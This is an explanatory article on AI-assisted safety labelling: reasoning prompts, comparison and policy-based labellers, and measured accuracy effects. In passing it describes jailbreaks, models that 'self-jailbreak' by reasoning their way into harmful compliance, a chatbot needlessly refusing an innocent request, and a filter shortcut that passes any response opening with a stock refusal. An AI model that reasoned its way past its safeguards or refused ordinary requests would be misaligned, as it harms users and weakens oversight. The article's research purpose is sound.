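# Reasoning Prompts for Identifying Harms in AI-Assisted Safety Labelling

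## What is AI-assisted safety labelling, and what does a reasoning prompt add?

AI-assisted safety labelling is the use of a language model to judge whether a piece of text is harmful. The text is usually a message sent to a chatbot or the chatbot's reply. The model is called the labeller, and its recorded judgement is a safety label. Developers use these labels to train chatbots, block dangerous messages and measure how safely a model behaves. Many labellers now write an analysis of the possible harms before giving the label, either because their developers trained them to or in response to an instruction called a reasoning prompt. Researchers disagree about whether the extra writing makes the labels better.

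### What the labels cover and what they are for

A labeller may judge whether the user's prompt asks for something harmful, whether the model's response contains or assists harm, or whether the response refuses the request. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained one labeller for all three tasks and explained why refusal needs its own label. Suppose a user asks "How to kill a Python process?", an innocent question about stopping a computer program. An over-cautious chatbot replies that it cannot help with violence, while a better one gives the command. Neither reply is harmful, so both get the same harm label, which doesn't reveal that the first was a needless refusal.

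The simplest label is a yes or no. Guard models, which developers train to label prompts or responses so that software can block the harmful ones, normally produce this kind of label. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) describes the standard design, in which the model reads the whole conversation and generates the word "safe" or "unsafe". The guard model in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) can also generate "controversial", for text that could be safe or unsafe depending on the context or on whose rules apply. Some of the guard models in *TRACE* (2026) also return a risk category, a numerical safety score or a written explanation.

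Scores were in use earlier at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, where crowdworkers rated from 0 to 4 how successfully they had gotten a chatbot to say something harmful. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict this rating from the conversation.

A labeller can also compare two responses to the same prompt and pick the less harmful one, which gives a preference label. Bai and colleagues showed their labeller a conversation, one written rule (a principle) and two responses marked (A) and (B), and ended the text with "The answer is:". They then recorded the probability that the model assigned to each letter. This is called a soft label, and it preserves near-ties in the data. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) found in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that the order of the two responses can sway the choice, especially in smaller models, so they asked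 for every label twice, with the order reversed the second time, and averaged the results.

Preference labels are mostly used for training. A developer uses many thousands of them to train a preference model, which scores responses and should give the preferred response in each pair the higher score. The developer then trains the chatbot with reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that uses this score as the reward. Bai and colleagues used an AI labeller for all 182,831 of their harmlessness comparisons and kept human labels only for helpfulness.

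Filtering happens while people are using the chatbot. When Rao and colleagues placed their labeller between users and a chatbot, the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) fell from 79.8% to 2.4%. Evaluators count labels to compare how often different models give harmful replies and how often they refuse harmless requests.

### Why models took over from people

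The most obvious reason to use AI for labelling is cost. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put a human preference label at about $1.30 and a machine-made one at one to two cents, with the machine figure also covering the cost of generating the conversation. They estimated the human figure from what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. In 2023, Lee and colleagues had estimated a smaller gap, though still more than tenfold. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) ran a test on 1,500 social media videos in which they paid $974 for professional reviewers, compared with $28 and $56 for the two most accurate models. The paper also cites the documented toll on reviewers who spend their working days with disturbing material.

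The gap widens when the rules change. When a company rewrites its policy, the written rules that say what counts as harmful, it may have to collect its human labels again. Bai and colleagues gave avoiding this work as one of their motives. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a labeller that takes the policy as input along with the content, so a developer can edit the rules without retraining the labeller. However, OpenAI found that conventional classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform it, and that safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all computing in some of its product launches.

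Machine labels were also good enough to train on. Lee and colleagues trained one chatbot on human preference labels and another on a model's. Human raters judged 88% of the replies from the chatbot trained on the model's labels harmless, compared with 76% for the one trained on human labels. In the video test, however, the professional reviewers were clearly more accurate than any of the models, though the models dated from 2024 and early 2025.

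### Chain of thought, and the hope behind it

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. At first, researchers obtained one by showing the model worked examples. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, found that the phrase "Let's think step by step" was often sufficient.

The method prompts the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by the phrase, and the model responds with its reasoning. The second prompt contains the question, the phrase and that reasoning, followed by words such as "Therefore, the answer is", which the model completes. This change alone raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder set of grade-school mathematics problems. There was no similar gain on commonsense questions.

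Bai and colleagues brought the phrase to safety labelling in the same year. Their labeller read the two responses and wrote out its reasoning before giving its verdict (the final label). This was partly meant to improve accuracy. A quick judgement may miss harms that aren't obvious from the message, whereas a labeller that has to write down who could get hurt, and how, may notice them. They thought such reasoning might help models "uncover more subtle harms or unintended consequences". They wrote this about critiques (written accounts of what is harmful or wrong in a response), but the idea applies equally to labels.

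They also wanted decisions that people could read. A paragraph of reasons lets a human reviewer check why the labeller chose "unsafe", instead of seeing only the label. OpenAI lets developers read its labeller's chain of thought for the same purpose.

There was reason to doubt that a reasoning prompt would improve safety labelling, because judging harm is unlike the symbolic and mathematical tasks where chain of thought helps most. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain of thought raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average score was 56.8 with it and 56.1 without. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) makes a similar case about safety labels, describing moderation as "a bounded labeling decision", unlike the open-ended, multi-step problems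 on which chain of thought has proved useful. That distinction may be too simple, because applying a long policy full of definitions and exceptions is much like solving a logic problem. Averages over other tasks therefore can't show whether chain of thought helps with labelling, and it has to be tested directly.

Those tests are hard to run because they need a comparison model that does not reason. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 published comparisons, not selected for relevance to safety, and found that 16 did nothing to stop the "direct answer" model from writing out its reasoning. This can greatly reduce the measured benefit of chain of thought. On competition mathematics, one commercial flagship gained 2.7 points over answers for which the researchers had only requested no working, but 16.0 points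 over answers that they cut off after a few words. The current flagships of three leading developers reason by default, and users cannot switch this off. A reasoning prompt can direct such models' reasoning towards harms, but it no longer determines whether they reason.

Levi and colleagues made the opposite mistake. They told their models to go through each text step by step but restricted the output to "YES" or "NO", so the models could not write out an analysis.

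### Reasoning before labelling and reasoning before answering

"Let's think step by step" has a bad reputation in some safety research, mainly because of its effect on how models answer harmful questions rather than on labelling. In *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!*, Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put 200 harmful questions to three OpenAI models of the GPT-3 family, with and without the phrase, and sorted the answers by hand into those that encouraged the harmful behaviour and those that discouraged it. The newest model, text-davinci-003, discouraged it in 78% of answers without the phrase and only 25% with it. The two older models seldom discouraged it even without the phrase, so their shares had less room to fall, dropping from 19% to 15% and from 19% to 18%.

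These models were asked to answer questions, so the steps they wrote led towards an answer. A labeller has to judge whether the same question is harmful, which is a different task and can go wrong in different ways. For their error analysis, Shaikh and colleagues read a sample of cases in which the phrase had turned a harmless answer into a harmful one. In 13% of them, the chain of thought included a statement that the behaviour was harmful, but the model generally still gave harmful output. If the task had been to label the question, the same chain might well have ended in the correct verdict.

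So neither the experiment nor later, more favourable results on answering are evidence about whether reasoning makes labels better or worse. OpenAI now trains its main models to reason about its safety policies before they answer, a method it calls deliberative alignment, and reports that they are safer on several measures than predecessors that did not reason. The old failure still occurs, though. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes models that, after training to reason about mathematics or code, reasoned their way into complying with harmful requests, for instance by assuming the user had a good motive. A small amount of training in safety reasoning reduced the problem.

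### How to measure a labeller

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 messages, human reviewers judge 100 to be harmful. A labeller flags 150 messages, 80 of them harmful. It therefore misses 20 harmful messages, wrongly flags 70 harmless ones and correctly passes the other 830. The table compares this labeller with a program that never flags anything.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Labeller | Program that flags nothing |
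|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all labels that are right | (80 + 830) / 1,000 | 91% | 90% |
| Recall | Share of harmful messages flagged | 80 / 100 | 80% | 0% |
| Precision | Share of flagged messages that are harmful | 80 / 150 | 53% | undefined |
| False positive rate | Share of harmless messages flagged | 70 / 900 | 7.8% | 0% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.533 × 0.8 / (0.533 + 0.8) | 0.64 | 0 |
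| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance | (0.91 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) | 0.59 | 0 |

Accuracy alone is misleading because harmless messages are so common. The program that flags nothing is useless, yet its accuracy is within one point of the labeller's.

Precision falls when a labeller raises false alarms, and recall falls when it misses harmful items. Flagging more items usually raises recall but lowers precision, and F1 is low whenever either measure is low. In the video test of Levi and colleagues, GPT-4o had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.83, while Gemini 2.0 Flash had 0.84 and 0.98. Their F1 scores, 0.87 and 0.91, are close, but GPT-4o missed far more of the risky videos and Gemini raised more false alarms. The human reviewers had an F1 of 0.98.

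Precision also depends on how common harm is. If the example's recall and false positive rate stay the same but only 10 of the 1,000 messages are harmful, the labeller catches 8 of them and wrongly flags 77 others, so its precision drops to about 9%. With 500 harmful messages, it would be 91%. Test sets tend to contain far more harm than ordinary traffic (55% of the videos were risky), so precision measured on a test set can greatly overstate a filter's precision in use. For this reason, some researchers fix the false positive rate at a low value and report the recall at that rate.

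Cohen's kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In the example, the reviewers call 10% of the messages harmful and the labeller calls 15% harmful. If both assigned their labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on "harmful" 1.5% of the time and on "harmless" 76.5%, or 78% in total. The actual agreement of 91% is 13 points above chance, out of a possible 22, so kappa is 13/22, or about 0.59.

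Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a ranking. Banerjee and colleagues measured agreement about which of two responses was more helpful. Two human annotators agreed on 80% of the pairs, with a kappa of 0.58. Two model judges agreed on 84% of a larger set of pairs, but their kappa was only 0.44, because more of that agreement would be expected by chance. On a version of kappa for more than two raters, the three annotators who labelled Rao and colleagues' test set for harm scored 0.55 on prompts and 0.50 on responses. The human labels used as the right answers in such tests are therefore open to dispute.

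## How is a model prompted to look for harms before it labels?

Reasoning prompts differ in how much of the search for harms the developer does in advance. Some developers add a single sentence asking the model to think step by step. Others supply written rules, or ask the model thousands of separate questions about one message.

Suppose a user says her grandmother has missed her tablets for two days and asks how many her grandmother should take today. The chatbot says to double the dose. Pharmacists usually advise against doubling up after a missed dose, and doing so is dangerous with some medicines. The exchange contains no offensive words, crime or ill intent, so a labeller will only find the harm by working out what might happen to the grandmother. For prompts that compare two responses, suppose the chatbot also wrote a second reply recommending the normal dose and a call to the pharmacist.

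### Comparing two responses under one principle

Bai and colleagues' plain comparison prompt gives the model the conversation, the principle and the two responses, and the model answers with a letter, (A) or (B), without reasoning first. For the reasoning version, the researchers replaced the closing words "The answer is:" with "Let's think step-by-step". They also switched to a model they had already trained as a helpful chatbot, because it usually wrote better reasoning than one trained only to continue text.

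The researchers placed several hand-written examples before the question, each with its own conversation, two responses and a sample of good reasoning. Language models tend to imitate such examples, so the examples influence both the length and content of what the labeller writes. In one, a parent asks how to talk to a daughter who got into a fight at school. The sample reasoning spends two or three sentences on each response and concludes that (B) is best. In another, a user asks about date-rape drugs, and both responses explain how to give them to someone. The sample reasoning finds both responses unacceptable but picks (A) because it at least mentions that this is illegal.

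In a comparison, the labeller always marks one reply as less harmful. If both replies about the tablets recommended a double dose, the label would not show that both were dangerous.

For each comparison, Bai and colleagues drew one principle at random from a list of 16. They found that this gave a more robust preference model than using a single principle throughout. But the choice of principle can matter a great deal for an individual label. If the labeller is simply asked which response is less harmful, it has good reason to consider an overdose. Under another principle, it is asked to compare the responses "in terms of toxicity, racism, sexism and social bias", and the two replies about the tablets are equal on those counts. No principle mentions medical advice. The closest refers to "physical or social harm", so the labeller has to supply the medical knowledge itself.

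The labeller can learn a format and a general attitude from the hand-written examples, but not how to apply a particular principle. Bai and colleagues inserted a randomly drawn principle into each example as well, but left the sample reasoning unchanged, so a principle about racism and sexism could come just before reasoning about whether a reply helps a worried parent.

In the tablets case, the labeller might write that (A) could cause an overdose, while (B) is cautious and correct and therefore the better response. The researchers then take the probability of each letter, as in the plain form. Because the labeller has normally already chosen a letter in its reasoning, that letter gets almost all the probability, so the researchers limit the probabilities to between 40% and 60% before training on them.

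### Writing the reasons in one call and the label in the next

Lee and colleagues split the work into two calls to the model. Their standard prompt starts with an introduction to the task, followed by optional worked examples, the conversation with two numbered responses, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". For the first call, they replace this ending with a request to explain which response is better, followed by the word "Rationale:". The model writes its reasons in up to 512 tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write).

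For the second call, they join the original prompt, the rationale and the standard ending. The researchers don't let the model write freely this time. They look at the probabilities it assigns to "1" and "2" as the next token. These don't add up to 100%, because the model also gives some probability to other tokens, so the researchers rescale them:

P(1) = p₁ / (p₁ + p₂)

If response 1, the double dose, gets a probability of 0.12 and response 2, the cautious reply, gets 0.68, the label is 0.15 for the double dose and 0.85 for the cautious reply.

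They then repeat the whole procedure with the responses in the opposite order and average the two results. They had tested three sizes of Google's PaLM 2 model on pairs of summaries and counted how often a model chose the same position in both orders, and therefore a different summary each time. The largest model did this in 18% of pairs and the smallest in 56%. In these cases, the largest model chose the first position 94% of the time, while the smallest chose the second 99% of the time, so a developer can't correct the bias by assuming that every model favours the same position.

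If the cautious reply scores 0.85 when it is listed second and 0.65 when it is listed first, its final score is the average, 0.75. A labeller that always gave 0.95 to the second reply would score the cautious reply 0.95 and then 0.05, for an average of 0.5. Swapping the order and averaging can thus turn a label that reflects only position into a tie, but it can't recover the right answer.

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) still used this method in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, which trained preference models on easy comparisons before hard ones. They used Llama 3.3 70B with two-call prompts that they credit to Lee and colleagues. The harmlessness prompt describes the labeller as "an expert rater of harmless assistant responses". The labeller must discuss the harmlessness of each response, explain which is better overall, and select the more harmless one. In the second call, the labeller receives the same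 prompt with the rationale added and gives the number of the response it selects.

The instructions don't define harm, whereas the instructions for rating summaries define coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality in a paragraph each. In the tablets example, a labeller could follow the prompt by discussing harmlessness only in terms of both replies being polite and well-meant. The first call also ends with a selection, so the second call will probably repeat it in most cases.

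For their own harmlessness training, Lee and colleagues used the prompt that had agreed best with human labels, which contained two worked examples and no reasoning. It asked for the *most* harmful response, so the labeller's choice was the one to avoid. Human raters judged 88% of the resulting chatbot's replies harmless. This is evidence for machine labels in general but not for reasoning prompts, because the labeller wrote no reasoning.

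### Checking a response against written rules

A developer can also give the labeller a policy. In the most thorough version, the prompt contains every rule, and the labeller must go through them one at a time, stating whether the response breaks each rule and why. It then ends with "safe" or "unsafe", which software reads as the label. Under a policy on weapons, hate speech, self-harm and medical advice, the labeller would write a short "no" for the first three rules, then note that the reply about the tablets gives a dose without asking which medicine is involved.

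Going through every rule makes it harder for the labeller to overlook one. It doesn't help with harms that the rules leave out. If a policy has no medical rule, a labeller that follows it exactly should call the double dose safe. Longer policies also take more work, since each rule adds text to read and at least a sentence to write. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is trained to label with this kind of prompt.

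*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) shortens the task by giving the model only the most relevant passages of the policy. The rules come from OpenAI's usage policies and a 53-page safety standard by MLCommons, an industry consortium, condensed to five pages. Software splits both documents into overlapping passages of about 1,000 characters and picks the three closest in meaning to the prompt and response.

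Three copies of a model then take the roles of "attacker", "defender" and "judge". The attacker receives the conversation and the three passages and argues that the response is unsafe. The defender argues that it is acceptable. Each gets a second turn to answer the other. The judge reads the debate and gives the response two scores from 1 (low) to 3 (high), one for how seriously it breaks the rules and one for its practical danger. A total of 2 or 3 means "safe", 4 means "borderline", and 5 or 6 means "unsafe".

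The attacker has to trace a realistic path from the response to actual harm. It also has to estimate how much work the response would save a malicious user, how much expertise it would make unnecessary, and how much sooner the harm could happen. Saving more than 60% of the effort counts as a high concern, and less than 30% as a low one. The defender has to look for exemptions such as research or education, for missing steps, and for the same information in legitimate sources. Both prompts begin with an instruction not to refuse, because a safety-trained model may mistake the analysis of a harmful request for the request itself.

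These questions work better for bomb-making instructions than for the tablets. The granddaughter isn't malicious, so the model has no attacker's effort to measure, but it can still describe how the grandmother might take too much.

The scoring rule is a bigger obstacle. A response with the highest score for practical danger (3) and the lowest for rule-breaking (1) totals 4, which is only "borderline". So if none of the three passages contains a rule that applies, the double dose may not be labelled "unsafe", however dangerous the judge thinks it is.

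A broad rule can catch a harm that no specific rule covers. In one test set, a response recommending cinnamon and raw eggs as a treatment for diabetes was labelled safe. CourtGuard labelled it unsafe under a rule against presenting false information as fact, and Suleymanov and colleagues concluded that the existing label was wrong. The same rule might catch the double dose.

To save money, the software also skips the debate and returns "safe" for any response that contains a stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist". A response that began with this apology and then gave dangerous instructions would therefore pass.

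CourtGuard averaged 87% accuracy and an F1 of 0.86 over eight test sets when all three roles used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. A single copy of that model with a reasoning prompt, but no rules or debate, reached 85% accuracy and an F1 of 0.82. CourtGuard's modest gain required five calls to the model instead of one.

The choice of rules mattered more on some tests. On a set of 300 jailbreak conversations, accuracy was 82% without retrieved rules, 84% with the MLCommons standard alone, and 89% when the researchers added OpenAI's policies. With Llama 3 70B instead, the MLCommons standard alone gave slightly worse results than no rules on three of four test sets.

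The clearest advantage of this form is that developers can change the rules without retraining. Suleymanov and colleagues replaced the safety policies with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism and had CourtGuard label 100 edits. It got 90% right, the same as gpt-oss-safeguard and slightly more than the ordinary gpt-oss-20b, which got 86%.

### Mapping who could be hurt, and how

Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) designed *SAFETYANALYST* to consider what would happen to people, whereas a policy mostly lists kinds of content. They built it with models from 2024, so its scores are out of date, but it remains the most detailed attempt to structure the search for harms.

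The prompt begins with a short scenario in which a user sends a given message and the chatbot complies with a helpful, specific answer. The model then goes through these steps:

1. List everyone who might be affected. These are the stakeholders, and they can be individuals, groups or institutions.
2. For each stakeholder, list the actions that might harm them, using a fixed set of risk categories.
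3. For each action, list its harmful effects on that stakeholder, using 15 types that range from death to ecosystem damage.
4. Rate the likelihood of each effect (low is under 30%, medium is 30–70% and high is over 70%), its extent (minor, significant, substantial or major), and whether it would be immediate.
5. Do the same for actions that might benefit the stakeholder, and for their beneficial effects.

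The answers form a tree that branches from stakeholders to actions to effects. A separate formula, which involves no language model, turns the tree into a harm score H:

H = Σ γ × W(action) × W(likelihood) × W(extent) × W(immediacy)

The sum runs over every effect of every action on every stakeholder. Each W is a weight, and γ reduces the contribution of delayed effects and of benefits. Benefits count as negative. If H is above zero, the verdict is "unsafe".

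The released system can't detect the bad advice about the tablets because it labels prompts, not responses. It assumes a helpful answer, and its input doesn't include the chatbot's actual reply. The grandmother question is safe to answer, so "safe" would be the correct label. To judge the reply, a developer would have to add it to the scenario. The tree might then contain the entries in the table below, which uses invented round weights: 0.4 for the action category, 0.5 for medium likelihood, 0.02 for low likelihood, zero for minor effects, and 0.1 as the discount on benefits. All other weights are 1.

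| Stakeholder and effect | Likelihood | Extent | Contribution to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmother: physical health risk | Medium | Substantial | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.200 |
| Grandmother: death | Low | Major | 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 |
| User: anxiety | High | Minor | 0.000 |
| User: relief at getting an answer | High | Significant | −0.1 × 1 = −0.100 |
| Total | | | 0.108, so "unsafe" |

The real system has 28 adjustable numbers. Sixteen are weights for categories of harmful action, five cover the likelihood and extent of harms, five do the same for benefits, and two are the discounts. Li and colleagues fitted them to 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, so that the score would separate the two groups as well as possible.

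The fitted weights have some odd consequences. Low-likelihood effects count for almost nothing, which is a poor fit for medicine, where a small chance of death can be the main reason for caution. Minor effects also count for almost nothing, and significant, substantial and major effects all count the same. A benefit counts about 8% as much as a harm.

The type of effect has no weight, so death and a damaged reputation count equally if their other ratings match. Li and colleagues suggest that a business could raise the weight on financial loss, but it would first have to add that weight to the formula. Developers can already change the weight of each action category and the discount on benefits. They can also refit the weights to labels from a particular community, though Li and colleagues left testing this with different populations to future work.

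Building the tree with a large general model is expensive. GPT-4o needed 2,981 queries, which cost $3.20, because it answered four questions about every effect. Li and colleagues therefore used large models to produce training data for small ones. Five models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated 18.5 million features (the entries and ratings in the trees) from about 19,000 prompts. Llama 3.1 70B handled 72% of the prompts. The researchers then trained two copies of the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, one to write the harms and one to write the benefits.

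They also added 13,838 jailbreak versions of the prompts to the training data. They paired each one with the tree for the plain version of the same request, so that the small models would learn to analyse what the user wanted and ignore the jailbreak wording.

SafetyAnalyst's average F1 on public test sets was 81.2 out of 100, compared with 71.7 for WildGuard, a guard model from 2024, and 81.6 for GPT-4. The averages weight each test set by its size, and one set of 9,450 prompts made up 55% of the total. WildGuard did badly on that set, partly because it failed on prompts in some languages other than English. In a simple average of the six reported scores, WildGuard scores slightly higher than SafetyAnalyst, at 87.0 to 86.6.

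Only one of the test sets contained harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. On the others, a program that flagged everything would get a perfect F1. On the mixed set, WildGuard's F1 was 91.7 on ordinary prompts and 85.5 on jailbreaks, compared with 90.9 and 79.6 for SafetyAnalyst. The results therefore don't show that mapping out the consequences produces more accurate labels than direct classification, but they don't show that it produces less accurate ones either, since the two systems had different base models and training data.

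Much of the tree also seems unnecessary for the label. Li and colleagues randomly shuffled one kind of rating at a time and measured the change in F1. On the ordinary prompts of the mixed set, shuffling the likelihood ratings lowered F1 from 90.9 to 82.0. Shuffling extent or immediacy left it above 90, and shuffling the benefits lowered it to 89.9. The ratings for extent, immediacy and benefits did little to improve the label, but they may still help a person understand a decision.

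### What each form can miss, and what it costs

With the open-ended prompts of Bai, Lee and their colleagues, the labeller finds the overdose only if it happens to consider that possibility. With a policy prompt, the labeller finds it if someone wrote a suitable rule, though CourtGuard also has to retrieve that rule. SafetyAnalyst's questions make the labeller consider the grandmother as someone who could be hurt, which is probably the best protection against overlooking her.

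A list of questions can't give a model knowledge it lacks. One test prompt asked for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under 12 months, which can cause a dangerous form of food poisoning. SafetyAnalyst missed the physical harm to the babies, even though its list of effects includes physical health risks. A labeller that hasn't learned that a medicine is dangerous at twice the dose could fail in the same way under any of these prompts.

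A long list of questions also produces doubtful answers, because a labeller that has to name effects for every possible stakeholder will name some that are far-fetched. Li and colleagues asked paid online workers about the entries written by their small models, and the workers found 76.5% of the stakeholders plausible but only 54.4% of the harmful effects.

A few sentences about two responses are the quickest for a human reviewer to read, but if they leave out a harm such as an overdose, the reviewer has to notice the omission without help. A rule-by-rule answer makes omissions easier to spot because each rule should have a finding next to it. With CourtGuard, the reviewer can compare the arguments with the policy passages. A legal expert did this for 33 privacy and copyright cases and agreed with the system in 93.9%.

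A SafetyAnalyst tree for a harmful prompt contains roughly 400 effects, too many to read for every label. A reviewer can use the formula to sort them by their contribution to the score. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how phishing scams work, which scored −0.05, just barely "safe". The largest harm was damage to the social standing of potential victims, which added 0.21. Their financial losses added only 0.07, because the model had rated them less likely. A reviewer can quickly see that this is a strange assessment of fraud, correct the rating and recalculate the score, which is a more precise correction than any of the other forms allows.

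The number of calls to the model gives a rough idea of the cost:

| Prompt form | What the labeller writes | Calls per label |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI comparison | A few sentences on each response | 1 |
| Two-call method | A short rationale, once for each order | 4 |
| Rule-by-rule policy prompt | A finding on every rule | 1 |
| CourtGuard | Four arguments and a judgement | 5 |
| SafetyAnalyst | Hundreds of rated effects | 2 with the trained models, 2,981 with GPT-4o |

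Calls vary in cost. In the two-call method, the rationales for pairs of summaries averaged 61 tokens, against 830 for the prompt. Lee and colleagues estimated six cents per label at GPT-4's 2023 prices, half of it for labelling each pair again with the summaries swapped. This estimate counts the prompt once for each order, although the second call in each order has to read it again. In CourtGuard, later speakers also receive the debate so far, so the input grows with every turn.

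SafetyAnalyst's trained models need only two calls, but each produces a very long output. Labelling one prompt took 6.12 seconds on a single high-end chip, compared with 0.22 seconds for WildGuard. Running the two models in parallel would halve that time. Even three seconds is a long delay for a filter that must approve every message before a chatbot can answer, but it matters much less to a developer labelling training data overnight.

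## Does a reasoning prompt make the labels more accurate?

A reasoning prompt sometimes makes the labels more accurate, but rarely by much. In tests of general models with no special training in labelling, researchers have reported effects on harm labels ranging from a loss of 2.4 percentage points to a gain of 4.4. The same kind of reasoning can add about 20 points when a model judges answers to mathematics and programming problems.

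### The first results, from 2022

Before training a model on machine labels, Bai and colleagues tested whether models could recognise harm. They used 438 comparisons, each with a conversation and two possible replies, and counted how often a model picked the better reply. An earlier Anthropic project had supplied 221 of the comparisons, which covered helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. By 2022 models got well over 90% of those 221 right, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. In some of the new comparisons the worse reply was harmless but evasive, so a labeller couldn't do well just by favouring refusals.

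Reasoning significantly improved the accuracy of the larger models, the biggest of which had 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and brought them closer to preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Averaging the probabilities from five sampled chains of thought for each comparison raised accuracy slightly further. The researchers presented these results in charts, without exact accuracies. With 438 comparisons, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the slight gain from averaging may have been luck.

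They also had models label 254 conversations as harmful or ethical, a test on which guessing would score 50%. Adding worked examples and reasoning to the prompt significantly improved accuracy. However, the set contained no borderline cases, because it included only conversations that both the crowdworker who took part and an independent reviewer had given an extreme harm score. In a third test, models sorted 287 conversations into nine kinds of harm. Bai and colleagues concluded that such work would be easier for more capable models, but they didn't discuss whether reasoning helped.

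The training runs are weaker evidence. The chatbot trained on reasoned labels was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than the one trained on plain labels. But the reasoned labels also came from a different kind of model, with a conversational prompt format and the limits on probabilities described earlier. Any of these changes could have caused the difference. The accuracy tests may share this problem, because it is unclear from their description which of the two kinds of model wrote the reasoning.

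### A cleaner test at Google

Lee and colleagues gave the same PaLM 2 model several versions of one prompt and measured how often its choice matched a human's. The plain version only asked the model to choose between two replies, while the detailed version added instructions like those that human raters receive. The table gives the results for harmlessness.

| Prompt | Without reasoning | With reasoning | Difference |
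|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no examples | 69.4% | 70.6% | +1.2 |
| Plain, one example | 71.7% | not reported | |
| Plain, two examples | 72.1% | not reported | |
| Detailed, no examples | 70.1% | 70.1% | 0.0 |
| Detailed, one example | 71.5% | 69.9% | −1.6 |
| Detailed, two examples | 71.6% | 69.2% | −2.4 |

For harmlessness labels, asking for reasoning improved accuracy only with the barest prompt. Worked examples improved accuracy more, but the benefit disappeared when the examples included reasoning and the labeller had to write its own reasoning. For summaries, reasoning added between 0.5 and 1.4 points in all four comparisons. The claim in the paper's introduction that chain of thought "consistently improves alignment" with human preferences therefore holds for summaries but not for harmlessness.

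Whether the gain of 1.2 points is more than chance depends on a number that Lee and colleagues don't report. They had 3,000 to 4,000 comparisons per task. If each prompt had labelled a separate sample of n comparisons, the difference between two scores near 70% would have a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 / n)

This comes to 2.3 points for 3,000 comparisons and 2.0 points for 4,000, so a gap of 1.2 points could easily arise by chance.

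Both prompts labelled the same comparisons, though, so a more sensitive test can use only the comparisons on which they disagreed. With 3,500 comparisons, a gap of 1.2 points means that the reasoning prompt got 42 more right. If the prompts disagreed on 350 comparisons, the reasoning prompt was right on 196 of them and the plain prompt on 154. Equally good prompts would differ by more than 1.96 × √350, or about 37, less than 5% of the time, so 42 would count as a real gain. If they disagreed on 700 comparisons, the threshold would be about 52, and a difference of 42 could easily be chance. The gain is convincing only if the prompts disagreed on fewer than about 13% of the comparisons.

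The loss of 2.4 points with two examples is larger than even the cruder margin of error. It is also the largest of four differences, and a large difference is more likely to occur by chance among four than in a single test. Still, the strongest statistical evidence in this experiment suggests that reasoning made harm labels worse.

An improvement of one or two percentage points in label accuracy can matter when a developer trains a model on the labels. Lee and colleagues trained one summarising model on labels that agreed with people 76.1% of the time and another on labels that agreed 78.0% of the time. Human raters preferred the second model's summaries in 59% of cases, or 55% after a correction for length. The more accurate labels came from a prompt with both reasoning and detailed instructions, so the improvement can't be attributed to reasoning alone.

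There may also be little room for improvement on this data. A small preference model that the researchers trained on human harmlessness labels agreed with new human labels only 72.1% of the time, the same score as the best prompt. If people disagree about which of two replies is less harmful, a labeller can't predict every choice, however carefully it reasons.

### Averaging over several chains of thought

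Lee and colleagues also tried averaging, though only on summaries, and found that it lowered agreement with people. Their usual labeller wrote its reasoning at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely next token. Repeated runs would produce the same chain of reasoning each time, so they raised the temperature to get 16 different ones.

| Chains averaged | Temperature | Agreement with people |
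|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78.0% |
| 16 | 0.3 | 76.2% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 75.1% |
| 16 | 0.7 | 74.0% |
| 16 | 1.0 | 72.8% |

Using 4 chains instead of 16 changed the results by no more than 0.4 points. The steady decline suggests that the higher temperature was the cause, and Lee and colleagues suspected that it produced worse reasoning. In one example at temperature 1.0, the labeller praised a summary for mentioning a diagnosis that only the other summary contained.

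This doesn't necessarily contradict the small gain that Bai and colleagues found. Lee and colleagues didn't report a result for one chain at a high temperature, so averaging may have recovered some, but not all, of the accuracy lost to the high temperature. Averaging might therefore help a developer who already samples at a high temperature but reduce accuracy for one who uses temperature 0.

### Does it matter whether the reasons come first?

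A model writes its output one token at a time, so it can't base a verdict on an explanation it hasn't written yet. If written reasoning improves the verdict, it should do so only when it comes first.

Chiang and Lee (2023), in *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models*, found otherwise. They had ChatGPT rate summaries and chatbot replies for qualities such as coherence and fluency, then measured the correlation with human ratings (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship). The correlation for the coherence of summaries varied widely with the instructions:

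| Instruction | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Give only a score | 0.34 |
| Answer a question about the score in any form | 0.46 |
| Give the score, then explain it | 0.56 |
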